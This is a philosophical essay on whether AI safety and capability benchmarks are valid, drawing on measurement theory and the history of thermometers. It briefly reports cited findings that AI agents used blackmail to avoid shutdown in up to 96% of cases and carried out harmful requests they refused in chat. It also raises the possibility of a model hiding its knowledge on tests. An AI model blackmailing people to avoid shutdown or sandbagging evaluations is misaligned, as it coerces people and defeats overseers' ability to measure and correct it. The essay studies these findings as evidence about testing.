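From the late 1980s, the psychologist Samuel Messick asked whether evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a test's scores and the decisions they base on them, rather than only what the test measures. Michael Kane, another theorist of testing, turned this into a procedure in which testers write out every step from a performance to a decision and then look for evidence for each. On this account, validity is a property of an interpretation or use of the scores. Cronbach and Meehl had already written that one validates "a principle for making inferences" and not a test, but Messick also considered the ethical consequences of using scores.

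For OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA, the argument would have roughly these steps:

- Scoring: the graders accept good answers and reject bad ones, and they treat refusals sensibly.
- Generalisation: a model that does well on these 108 questions would do well on others of the same kind.
- Extrapolation: a model that can repair a protocol on paper could help a novice in a laboratory.
- Decision: a model that could give such help needs stronger safeguards.

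An advantage of this account is that it allows the same score to be valid for one use and invalid for another. OpenAI, for example, treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. To show that the agent could help a novice, the company would have needed strong evidence for the extrapolation step. To justify extra safeguards, it needed only a reasonable chance that the step was correct and a judgement that the possible harm was severe. A company that cited a low score as a reason to release a model without safeguards would need much better evidence.

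Whether a whole community can be wrong about a test's validity depends on what counts as support for a step in the validity argument. If evidence can support a step or fail to regardless of what anyone thinks, everyone may overlook a gap. For example, evaluators might all take a low score as a sign of ignorance when the model was holding back what it knew. But Kane describes validation as judging how plausible an argument's assumptions are, and what seems plausible depends on who is judging. If a step counts as supported once the relevant experts find it convincing, those experts cannot all be wrong about the test's validity, and the account gives a sceptic little reassurance. A defender can reply that plausible assumptions are those the evidence favours, not those that happen to persuade. In practice, though, a safety team usually writes the argument and colleagues in the same field judge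 it.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares the three accounts as foundations for testing language models. Freiesleben objects that Messick and Kane say a lot about what follows from a score but little about what the construct is. Asking evaluators to defend the extrapolation step does not explain what helping a novice consists of. Kane partly concedes the point, accepting that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need support from a network.

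### An attribute that causes the scores

In *The Concept of Validity*, the psychologists Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. In *Validity and Truth*, they define validity as the truth of the sentence "Scores on test X measure attribute Y", and add that the sentence's truth conditions depend on what "measures" means.

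Neither definition refers to anyone's beliefs. If every evaluator accepts a test whose scores respond to something other than what it is meant to measure, the test is still invalid and they are all wrong. Separating a test's validity from the evidence for it gives a clear meaning to the fear that everyone might be mistaken, but it doesn't provide a way to find out whether they are.

Borsboom and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how the attribute affects the scores, not how it relates to other attributes. Cronbach and Meehl had also recommended watching how people arrive at their answers, but as one kind of evidence among many. For example, if pupils fail a mathematics test mainly because they misread the questions, their low scores do not mean that they are bad at mathematics.

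GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra share the same weights but score differently. If the test is meant to measure the knowledge in the weights, something else, such as Astra's more frequent refusals, must have caused the difference. If it is meant to measure what a user can get out of the product, refusals are part of that attribute, and the scores may reflect a real difference in it. The causal condition therefore requires evaluators to decide which attribute they mean before they can ask what causes the scores.

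The cause of a model's good exam answers may be whatever inside the model also produces good advice. It cannot be uplift, because uplift also depends on the person using the model and on the other tools available. Evaluators could look for this shared cause by training some laboratory knowledge out of a model and checking whether its score and its advice both get worse.

Freiesleben doubts that this account suits language models. He finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving as people do when they reason. Researchers who study models' inner workings have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing a particular landmark, but not for reasoning in general. On this account, if the attribute does not exist, no benchmark can measure it. Freiesleben considers that too strict, because talking about capabilities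 helps people describe and predict what models do.

A defender could say that a capability is simply a pattern of behaviour. The causal condition would then no longer apply, because a model's behaviour on one kind of task does not normally cause its behaviour on another. Freiesleben argues that this would leave little to distinguish the account from the network account.

Borsboom and colleagues could accept the part of this objection that concerns evidence. Nobody has found a mechanism for reasoning in general, but one may exist, and their definition may still describe what evaluators hope is true of a test. This reply works less well against the doubt about what it means for a model to possess reasoning.

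### Freiesleben's case for networks

Freiesleben recommends that evaluators design the network before writing any tests. For reasoning, he would begin with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which treats reasoning as a combination of narrower tasks, such as continuing a sequence or solving a logical puzzle. Evaluators would build a benchmark for each task and combine the scores. They would then check, across many models, whether reasoning scores rise with working memory scores and are unrelated to emotional intelligence scores. If the results did not fit the network, they would revise the benchmarks or the network.

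Borsboom and colleagues objected that hardly any psychological term has a network rich enough to determine what it refers to. Freiesleben replies that this is a practical limit, because psychologists find it hard to give the same people many tests, whereas evaluators can easily run the same models on many benchmarks. He answers the complaint that correlations are never enough by arguing that any real causal structure would produce systematic correlations, so fitting the network is at least a necessary condition.

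Cronbach and Meehl noticed exceptions to this condition. Two tests of the same construct can have a low correlation if some other attribute raises scores on one and lowers them on the other. For example, if one biology test counts refusals as wrong and another counts them as right, thorough safety training will lower a model's score on the first and raise it on the second. A low correlation is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof that a test is invalid.

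Freiesleben's proposal is harder to apply to safety than to reasoning. He can borrow a mature theory of reasoning from psychology, but evaluators have no equally mature theory of what makes advice useful to a novice in a laboratory. When theory and data conflict, he would usually doubt the benchmark first. That is sensible if the theory has survived many tests. But if the theory is only a set of common assumptions, evaluators may reject a good benchmark because it contradicts a mistaken belief.

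### Validation without a theory

In *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (2016), the philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron made a similar complaint about well-being questionnaires. They accept that researchers can in principle validate a measure by fitting together many kinds of evidence, but they argue that in practice researchers often avoid the question of what well-being is. Instead, researchers check that a new questionnaire correlates with other questionnaires and with things people commonly associate with well-being. A questionnaire based on a mistaken idea of well-being can pass these checks if the other questionnaires and common opinion share the mistake.

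Common belief deserves some weight. "Harmful" is an ordinary word, and a test that contradicted nearly everything people believe about harm would probably be measuring something else. But common belief becomes a problem when evaluators use it to decide which results count as a failure of the test. Suppose they are confident that a developer's newest model is safer than its last one, and they discard any benchmark that ranks it lower. The benchmarks they keep will all confirm their belief, whether or not it is true. This case is some of the best support for P3, the premise that passing a check shows only acceptance, because passing here shows little more than agreement with what the field already thought. But evaluators don't have to choose their benchmarks this way.

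Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the validity of many popular measures is unknown because few researchers use networks to quantify it, as Cronbach and Meehl recommended. He calls for more rigorous tests. If Alexandrova and Haybron are right, more testing will not be enough, because researchers also need a good theory of the construct to know which correlations to expect.

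### How AI tests fare

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the reviews that apply these ideas to AI. It covers 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, selected from 46,114 papers from six leading conferences using keywords, a language model and human reviewers. The 29 expert reviewers recorded how each paper defined what it was measuring, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims.

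| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar things | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions that papers did give to be contested, so only about 41% of all the papers had a definition that the reviewers considered widely agreed. Alignment benchmarks often had contested definitions, and the review gives "harmlessness" as an example. On the network account, this is a serious problem, because people who define harmlessness differently may draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

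The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The reviewers also disagreed fairly often. When two of them assessed the same 46 papers, their average kappa was 0.524, using a version of the statistic that treats every possible answer as equally likely by chance. The figures are therefore approximate, but a few percentage points either way would not make statistical testing common. The review largely leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, so it provides little evidence about the tests in system cards.

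Yu and colleagues looked only at safety benchmarks. They coded 210 of them for which risks each benchmark covers, how it quantifies risk and how its scores connect to the world. Of these, 170 (81%) test only for known types of risk with prepared triggers, such as a fixed list of harmful requests. In 79%, the main or only result is a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for the distinctions. In 68%, evaluators give the model a single prompt and do not continue the conversation. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative.

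They also show that a refusal rate can be a poor measure of risk. Their correction multiplies the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic content and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, so it failed to refuse about three times as often in the sexual category. Requests for sexual content were also about 42 times as common in a collection of real chatbot conversations, at 5.93% against 0.14%. By the formula, the model would let through about 7 requests for hateful or toxic content and 900 for sexual content in every 100,000 queries, a ratio of about 130. (The paper gives a figure of about 120 for sexual content, which does not follow from its formula.) The corrected number still measures exposure rather than harm, because it does not account for severity.

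*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) is about questionnaires that describe a situation to a model and ask it to judge an action or say what it would do. In one example, the model is a babysitter who can either keep a child safe or expose the child to something potentially lethal. Almost anyone can see which answer the evaluators want. Developers also deploy models as agents, inside a "scaffold" of software that gives them tools, memory and the means to carry out long tasks. To infer from a questionnaire that such an agent is safe, evaluators must assume that the model's answers predict its behaviour inside the scaffold, and that it behaves similarly across real situations.

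Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young mainly attack the assumption about scaffolds. A questionnaire usually states the morally important facts, whereas an agent may have to piece them together from emails and files. An agent also acts through many small steps instead of choosing from a short list, responding to feedback as it works. The scaffold changes how the model plans and what it can remember.

The paper reports no new experiments and relies on other researchers' results. In one study, a scaffold raised a model's success rate on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. In another, models that usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out when acting as agents. A third study found that agents used blackmail to avoid a shutdown in up to 96% of cases, although the users' requests were harmless.

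The puzzle shows that a scaffold can change what a model is able to do, but it doesn't show that a scaffold can change what the model is inclined to do. The blackmail figure is alarming, but it would count against questionnaires only if the same models had given reassuring answers to them. The comparison of refusals is the most direct evidence, because it involves the same harmful actions in both settings. Even so, if scaffolds made every model less safe by a similar amount, answers in a chat could still rank the models correctly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and accept that questionnaires may be valid for narrow risks in chat. For broader claims, they want evaluators to show that a test can detect a dangerous tendency in models already known to have it.

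The request set avoids one weakness of questionnaires because evaluators observe whether the model refuses or complies instead of relying on its predictions about itself. But the refusal rate may be a valid measure of how a chatbot handles harmful requests and still be a poor guide to what an agent with the same weights will do.

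## How a first standard of measurement can be checked

For many safety constructs, evaluators have no better measure to check a refusal rate or a biology score against. The makers of the first thermometers had the same problem, yet their successors built instruments that almost everyone now trusts. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, reconstructed this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), and philosophers disagree about what the history shows.

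### Why temperature was hard to measure

A thermometer maker can mark 0 where the mercury stands in melting ice, mark 100 where it stands in the steam of boiling water, and divide the space between into 100 equal parts. An alcohol thermometer made the same way will match the mercury one at 0 and 100 but not in between. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one reads 26, according to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Chang's book.

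Equal marks on a thermometer stand for equal steps of temperature only if the fluid expands evenly with heat. Testing a fluid for this means raising the temperature in equal steps and watching how much the fluid expands, which requires a thermometer already known to be right. The same difficulty arises whenever people infer an unobservable quantity X from an observable Y. They need a law of the form X = f(Y), but to test the law they need values of X, which they can get only by using the law. Tal (2013) explains in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* that testing a theory of a quantity requires a reliable way of measuring it, which can itself be tested only with a theory of the quantity. Philosophers call this circle the coordination problem.

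Even the fixed points of the temperature scale had to be worked out by experiment. Yu and colleagues mention the freezing point of water as the kind of physical anchor that safety benchmarks lack, but in the eighteenth century the other fixed point, boiling, was much less steady than textbooks now suggest. Granados Mateo (2026), in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, reports that the best thermometers then differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air, and the airless water reached 112.2°C before it boiled explosively. Experimenters eventually got a dependable fixed point by holding the thermometer in steam at a standard pressure instead of putting it in the water. They chose steam because it gave steady results, and agreeing to use the water instead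 would not have made its readings equally steady.

De Luc also tried to find the right fluid. He reasoned that mixing equal amounts of water at 0°C and 100°C should produce water at 50°C, so a good thermometer should read 50. He calculated other temperatures in a similar way. Where he calculated 40°C, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol thermometer 33.7 and a water thermometer 19.2, so he chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton objected in 1808 that nobody had established this, and his own theory implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy's theory implied that they were cooler. To settle the matter, they needed to measure how much heat water takes up at different temperatures, which required a thermometer they could trust.

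### Regnault's test

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault asked a more modest question, whether thermometers of one type agree with one another when they differ in details that should not matter, such as the kind of glass. This is the test of comparability. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must give the same reading in the same circumstances. If two disagree, at least one is wrong, and the experimenter can tell this without knowing the true temperature.

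Regnault's test needs almost no theory of heat, unlike De Luc's method of mixtures. It does need what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. Chang thinks that neither logic nor experience can justify this principle. In his view, people rely on it because they cannot accept anything that violates it as real, though he allows that it might still be false. Regnault's case therefore supports P2, the premise that evaluators can check a standard only against other things they accept, because he had to accept the principle before he could begin.

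Mercury thermometers failed the test. Regnault compared ones made with four kinds of glass and found that their readings diverged above 100°C, most widely between ordinary glass and crystal from Choisy-le-Roi.

| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
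| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

Air thermometers did much better. Regnault compared two thermometers filled with air at different densities, so that at 0°C the pressure was about 763 millimetres of mercury in one and 583 in the other. Up to about 340°C, their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees. But the choice of gas mattered. When an air thermometer read 320.68°C, one filled with a different gas read 317.73°C, although Dalton and Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac had both concluded in 1802 that all gases expand alike. Regnault decided to use only air thermometers for temperatures above 100°C.

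Regnault's air thermometer relied on a mercury thermometer to measure the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes. Chang defends this. The tubes held little air, so an error there would hardly change the result, and mercury was least unreliable at the moderate temperatures involved. Most importantly, the test compared the final readings, which would have to agree however Regnault arrived at them.

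Comparability does not show that air thermometers are right. They might all depart from the true temperature by the same amount, just as raters who follow one guideline can all miss the same harmful replies. Regnault did not establish that air expands evenly, according to NYU's slides on a later chapter, and his tests stopped at temperatures well below those of a pottery kiln. He could have kept varying details of construction indefinitely, so at some point he had to judge that he had tested enough. The method was also not guaranteed to single out one type of thermometer, since several types might have passed and still disagreed with one another, or every type might have failed.

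A supporter of mercury thermometers could also have defended them by specifying one kind of glass. Mercury thermometers made with ordinary glass might then have passed the test, but only because the rule excluded the variation that had exposed the problem. Air thermometers depended less on such restrictions.

Regnault's test matters to the consensus argument mainly because he chose the glasses and the densities but could not choose the readings. The test was therefore an outside check, although it checked only consistency. P3, the premise that passing a check shows only acceptance, does not describe it well. The evidence for air was that air thermometers agreed with one another, and they would have agreed even if every physicist in Europe had preferred mercury.

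### Operationalism and conventionalism

A philosopher can avoid the coordination problem by denying that temperature is anything beyond the operations used to measure it. The physicist Percy Bridgman wrote in 1927 that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, called operationalism, mercury and alcohol thermometers measure two different quantities, so their readings cannot conflict.

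Bridgman had practical reasons for this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Every known gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to ask what "pressure" meant where nobody could measure it. He made the same point about length, since people measure the distance to a goal post with a metre stick and the distance to the moon by timing light. He thought that, strictly, what each method measures should have its own name. He accepted a single name as a practical convenience if the methods gave the same results wherever both could be used.

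The philosopher Donald Gillies objected that if a method defines a concept, the method is automatically valid and nobody can ask whether it works. Carl Hempel objected that science would have endless concepts of length and temperature and could no longer connect them in simple laws. Realists, who think that measurable properties exist independently of how people measure them, add that operationalism makes it hard to understand what scientists mean by error, or why they try to reduce it. Bridgman later admitted that his famous sentence was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

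An operationalist about the biology test would say that a model's ability to help a novice is just its score on the test. The test could then never be wrong, as on the constitution reading of the worry. But the developer wants to know whether people with the model will succeed at things they could not otherwise do, and defining the ability as the score would not settle that. The developer would need a new word for such success and would still have to ask how well the score predicts it.

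Conventionalists make a weaker claim. Ernst Mach argued that "equal steps of temperature" has no definite application until scientists choose a standard fluid, so there is no fact about which fluid expands evenly. Hans Reichenbach argued similarly about the statement that a measuring rod keeps its length when it is moved. No experiment could confirm this statement, because a force that stretched or shrank everything equally would be undetectable. Reichenbach concluded that the statement is neither true nor false and serves as a rule for using the word "length". Earlier, in 1920, according to *Coordination and Measurement*, he had also treated some principles of this kind as preconditions for picking out a quantity at all, which is close to the role of the principle of single value in Regnault's test.

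Mach could accept all of Regnault's readings, which show that mercury in unspecified glass makes a poor standard but not that air expands evenly. Tal objects that conventionalists treated such choices as a convenient way to keep the laws of physics simple and overlooked how much experiment went into them. Conventionalism also makes a change of standard look sudden and arbitrary, but Tal points out that the designers of the present atomic time scale took great care to keep it compatible with the older astronomical scales while making it less uncertain.

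A conventionalist can reply that experiments narrow the choice and people choose among the remaining standards by convention. That position is sensible, but it is much too weak to support the sceptic's consensus argument. If experiments can eliminate a standard that everyone would have been happy to keep, acceptance decides only between the standards that are left.

### Epistemic iteration

Chang, Bas van Fraassen and Tal accept that measurement and theory depend on each other, but deny that this circularity undermines measurement. They hold a form of coherentism, in which a standard is supported by how well it fits with other standards and with theory. Chang describes a process he calls epistemic iteration, in which scientists start from an imperfect standard and use what they learn with it to correct it.

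People first judged temperature by touch, which can roughly order things from cold to hot. They then built thermoscopes, in which a fluid rises and falls but which have no numbered scale. They had reason to trust a thermoscope because it mostly agreed with touch, and because it was steadier than touch, they could use it to correct their impressions. Thermometers with fixed points made the ordering more precise. Better thermometers let scientists test predictions about heat more precisely, and the improved theory helped them build still better thermometers. Similarly, psychologists first trusted Binet's intelligence scale because it agreed with teachers' opinions, but later came to prefer the scale to those opinions.

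According to van Fraassen, scientists cannot answer either "What is temperature?" or "What counts as measuring it?" without some idea of the answer to the other, so they improve both answers together. This process seems unjustified only to someone who demands a starting point without assumptions. Whether any justification has such a starting point is a general problem in epistemology.

Circular reasoning is vicious if it only gives back what people assumed, but the history of temperature includes results that nobody had assumed. When Henry Cavendish designed an experiment to find the freezing point of mercury, he had to assume that mercury keeps contracting regularly as it cools. Claude Pouillet later determined the same point with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which measures temperature electrically. As Granados Mateo describes, the methods converged at around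 −40°C. Each relied on an unproven assumption, but the assumptions concerned different materials and effects, so the results would have been unlikely to match if the assumptions had been badly wrong. This is stronger evidence than agreement between air thermometers alone, because a fault in one method is less likely to affect the others.

Thermometers also came to agree with a definition of temperature that does not depend on any particular fluid. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, based this definition on the theory of heat engines and revised it after James Joule's work on energy. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* reports that experiments by Joule and Thomson established the "practical agreement" of Regnault's air thermometers with Thomson's scale. Regnault could not have known in 1847 that his thermometers would agree with it. The experiments relied on assumptions about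 gases, but by then physicists had stated those assumptions clearly enough to correct them.

Measurements that agree can still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that inaccurate measurements may share a bias, which averaging them would not remove. The same concern arises in Chang's own history, where critics rejected the furnace temperatures that Josiah Wedgwood had measured by how much pieces of clay shrank. Chang writes that each of the critics' standards "was as poorly established as Wedgwood's own", and that their main strength was their agreement with each other. Whether that was enough depends on how different the critics' methods were. They included timing how long a hot object took to cool and measuring the expansion of air, which are unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

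Scientists also sometimes adjust their measurements to suit a theory. Dalton's law, that elements combine in whole-number proportions, at first conflicted with some of the best measurements. The historian Thomas Kuhn argued that chemists improved their techniques only by assuming that the law was true. This can look like fitting the evidence to the theory, but Kuhn argued that more precise measurement eventually exposes anomalies that the theory cannot explain. The practice is therefore defensible as long as the corrected methods can still produce results that contradict the theory. Evaluators do not meet this condition if they discard every benchmark that ranks the newest model as less safe.

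### Can a standard be wrong about itself?

Until 1960 a metal bar in Paris served as the standard metre. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that people can say neither that this bar is a metre long nor that it is not. He added that he was describing the bar's special role in measuring, not giving it an extraordinary property. If he was right, some standards are beyond criticism because people use them to judge everything else, and a sceptic might say the same of an evaluation standard.

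Saul Kripke thought that Wittgenstein must be wrong. Salmon's *How to Measure the Standard Metre* quotes Kripke asking why a stick that is 39.37 inches long is not one metre long. This question does not settle much by itself, because inches need a standard too, and the same puzzle arises over whether the standard inch is an inch long.

Kripke considers someone who introduces "one metre" as the name for the length that a certain stick has at a certain time. That person knows, without measuring, that the stick is one metre long at that time. But the stick might have had a different length at that moment, for instance if someone had heated it. In a passage that Baumann quotes in *What Does Kripke Mean by "A Priori"?*, Kripke concludes that the statement can be known without investigation but could have been false. *The standard metre in Paris* (2008) argues that this does not answer Wittgenstein's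 point. On both views, though, nobody could have discovered by measuring that the stick was not a metre long when the definition took effect. Kripke's account also allows the stick to be a different length the next day.

Until 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of one metal cylinder, the international prototype, so the cylinder could not weigh more or less than a kilogram. Yet over the years its mass and the masses of its official copies drifted apart, and comparing them could not show which had changed. Under the definition, if the cylinder lost a little metal, everything else became slightly heavier in kilograms. Metrologists, the scientists who maintain measurement standards, still took the drift as a sign that the prototype was a poor standard.

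The definition of the kilogram adopted in 2019 fixes the numerical value of the Planck constant, a constant of quantum physics, at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ kg m² s⁻¹. No experiment can show that this number is wrong, because people chose it to define the unit. But to weigh something, a laboratory still has to build apparatus that puts the definition into practice, and that apparatus can be faulty.

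People decide what a kilogram is, but not how many kilograms a stone weighs. The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit does not affect any claim about heat either, since the formula °F = °C × 9/5 + 32 translates every statement from one scale to the other. The choice of thermometer fluid matters more, because replacing mercury with water would change which steps in temperature count as equal, and so which laws about heat come out true. According to the slides' figures, four equal steps of 25 degrees on a mercury thermometer correspond to steps of 5, 21, 31 and 43 degrees on a water thermometer.

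An evaluation standard contains both kinds of choice. OpenAI could rename its "High" class or report scores out of 50 without changing any claim about its models. Setting the indicative threshold at 80% is also a decision, but it can be reckless or overcautious. The claim that models above the threshold could meaningfully help a novice can be false even if everyone accepts the threshold. P1, the premise that accepted judgements determine which scores are correct, may therefore hold for the scoring rule without holding for this claim.

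### Whether the model carries over to safety

Evaluators could imitate Regnault by having several teams independently write biology tests to the same specification and give them to the same models. If the scores differed widely, the specification would have failed as mercury did. Desai and colleagues found weak correlations between benchmarks for the same safety concept, which looks like a failure of this kind. But Regnault could conclude that some of his thermometers were wrong only because he assumed that temperature has a single value, and benchmark makers with different ideas of safety cannot make that assumption about safety.

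The assumption is reasonable for uplift if evaluators specify the person, the task and the other tools available. It is much less reasonable for how harmful a request for insults is, because that may depend on who is asking, who will read the insults and what the raters care about.

Tal doubts that iteration can stabilise psychological constructs the way it stabilised physical quantities. Researchers who validate well-being questionnaires face something like the coordination problem, because they have to ask whether the questionnaires measure what they should and whether to define well-being by the questionnaires that correlate best. But the answer also depends on ethical considerations, which vary with context. Tal cites Alexandrova for this point and Leah McClimans for the argument that uniform questions are not always desirable, since open-ended ones can draw out more relevant information.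 A standard could therefore get worse even as it becomes more precise and uniform.

Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt describe a related problem with concepts such as poverty, whose boundaries are fuzzy and shift with context. They argue that a single number leaves out part of what such a concept means, so researchers should use several measures, chosen according to their purpose and values. "Harmlessness" seems to be such a concept. The problem is less serious for the biology test, because whether a novice's cell culture grows does not depend on anyone's values, although how much uplift a developer should tolerate does.

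The lack of an accepted theory of AI capability is a separate difficulty. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) describes AI evaluation as a "wild-west" of practices whose results nobody can properly compare. Capability, robustness and alignment are at best partly overlapping or ill-defined, and evaluators have to infer them from indirect signs. Systems also change as developers train them further, and their performance depends heavily on context. Early students of temperature also lacked a good theory, but they could melt ice again the next day and expect much the same result.

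Perrier proposes a formal measurement theory for AI that would combine several existing traditions. One is the representational theory of measurement, which treats a scale as a mapping from relations between things to relations between numbers. If one model is at least as capable as another, its number should be at least as high. Such a scale is possible only if the relation meets certain conditions, for instance that if model A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as capable as C. The theory also determines which arithmetic is meaningful on a given scale. An object at 60°C is not twice as hot as one at 30°C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. Similarly, a model that scores 80% is not necessarily twice as capable as one that scores 40%. Perrier argues that engineers' methods of risk analysis require numbers whose scale type is known. He also argues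 that even a proof that some attribute cannot be measured rigorously would be useful.

Such a theory would expose much careless arithmetic, but it would not supply the missing link between a score and uplift. Any ranking by score meets the condition about A, B and C because numbers always do. To learn whether capability itself meets it, evaluators would have to compare models' capability without using the score, which is the coordination problem again. Perrier also writes that what AI is depends on how people choose to measure it. This is plausible if it means that measurements shape what researchers can know, but if it means that a capability is whatever a test records, it is open to Gillies's objection to Bridgman.

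Evaluators can begin without a complete theory, as Regnault did. Something like fixed points would help them more. For the biology test, these could be two kinds of help whose effect on novices a laboratory trial had already measured, such as ordinary web search at the low end and an experienced tutor at the high end. Evaluators could then see where a model's help falls between the two, and whether its score on the written test puts it in the same place.

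## Whether every check rests on something already accepted

A laboratory trial could supply fixed points for the biology test, but only if evaluators accept that the supervisors recorded the results correctly, that the novices had no other help and that the statistics were sound. If someone doubts the records, evaluators can check them against something else, but they will have to accept that too. This seems to lead directly to P2, the premise that evaluators can check a standard only against other things they accept. Philosophers have argued about the general problem since antiquity.

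### The problem of the criterion

The problem comes down to us from Sextus Empiricus, a sceptic and member of the Empirical school of medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* places him somewhere between 100 CE and the first half of the third century. To settle a disagreement about what is true, people need a criterion, a way of telling true beliefs from false ones. But they also disagree about the criterion, and to choose the right one they seem to need to know already which beliefs are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* puts the problem as two questions:

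1. Which propositions are true?
2. How can we tell which propositions are true?

The makers of a set of test requests have to decide which requests are harmful and which guideline would identify them, and each question seems to need an answer to the other first. To judge a guideline, they need to know some requests it should catch, but to explain why it should catch those requests, they need some idea of what harm is.

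Roderick Chisholm, the philosopher who revived the problem in the twentieth century, thought there were three responses. A particularist starts from particular cases. A particularist team would begin with requests that nobody would call harmless, such as how to make nerve gas, and write a guideline to fit them. A methodist starts from a criterion and uses it to decide the cases. A sceptic concludes that nobody can answer either question.

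Chisholm argued that all three beg the question, including the sceptic. The sceptic assumes that neither question has an answer independent of the other, and that if so, neither has an answer at all. Chisholm chose particularism. He thought a methodist's criterion would be sweeping and arbitrary, and that the empiricist version would rule out many things people plainly know. He admitted that his choice also begged the question and wrote that "the problem of the criterion has no solution".

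Other philosophers recommend reflective equilibrium, which has no fixed starting point. People begin with both judgements about cases and general principles, and revise whichever fits worst until they reach the best overall explanation. The *HarmThoughts* annotators did something similar when they refined their definitions while labelling. However, people who all overlook one type of harm may reach an equilibrium that leaves it out.

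### Epistemic circularity

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asked how serious a problem such a circle is. Suppose someone wants to show that sight is reliable. She lists many beliefs that people formed by looking, such as that there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and notes that nearly all were true. But to know that the goldfinch was there, she has to look for herself or ask someone who did. Even if she set up a camera, someone would have to look at the photograph.

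An argument is epistemically circular if it supports the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from that source. It differs from a logically circular argument, which has its conclusion among its premises. Alston calls a source basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability must use premises drawn from it. He finds it plausible that perception, memory and reasoning are basic.

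Alston thinks that an epistemically circular argument can support its conclusion. On many theories of perception, a person has good reason to believe there is a goldfinch if she seems to see one and nothing counts against it. She does not first need a reason to believe that sight is reliable. She can therefore have good reason to believe premises like this one before she concludes that sight is reliable, and those premises can support that conclusion.

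A critic may object that looking gives her a reason only if she also has grounds for trusting it. Alston replies that the critic would then have to explain why looking plus those grounds is enough. If that combination also needs grounds for trusting it, so does the next, and so on without end. Some condition has to be enough without further defence, and Alston sees no reason why looking alone should not be that condition.

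Alston's argument relies on the difference between having justification for a belief and actively justifying it. Most people have good reason to believe their eyes, although they have never argued for it. But nobody can actively justify everything. A person who defends a belief, then every premise of the defence, then every premise of that, will sooner or later appeal to the claim she set out to establish. However well people defend a belief, they cannot also defend everything the defence relies on, so Alston concludes that no belief can have what he calls full reflective justification.

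Alston later described the drawback of his view in a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*. If crystal balls were reliable, their own record could be used to show it in just the same way. Telling someone who wants to know which sources to trust that a reliable source can be used to show its own reliability is "to offer a stone instead of bread".

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel illustrates this worry with a driver called Roxanne, whose petrol gauge is reliable, though she doesn't know that. Each time she looks at the gauge, she notes that it reads "full" and, because she believes it, that the tank is full. After many readings, she concludes that the gauge has always been right. Hardly anyone would accept this as a way to check a gauge. An evaluator would make the same mistake by taking an AI judge's verdict on each reply as the truth about that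 reply, then reporting that the judge had been right 1,000 times out of 1,000.

Roxanne would have reached the same conclusion even if her gauge had been broken. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false, a condition they call sensitivity. The condition has fallen out of favour as an account of all knowledge, because some ordinary knowledge about the unobserved fails it, but it is still useful to ask whether a check meets it. Alvin Goldman suggests that randomly unreliable eyesight would be detectable, because it would produce many inconsistent beliefs. A systematic fault in eyesight might not be. Regnault's comparison of thermometers could likewise expose inconsistent readings but might miss a systematic fault. Some circular checks can therefore expose certain failures, though Roxanne's can expose none.

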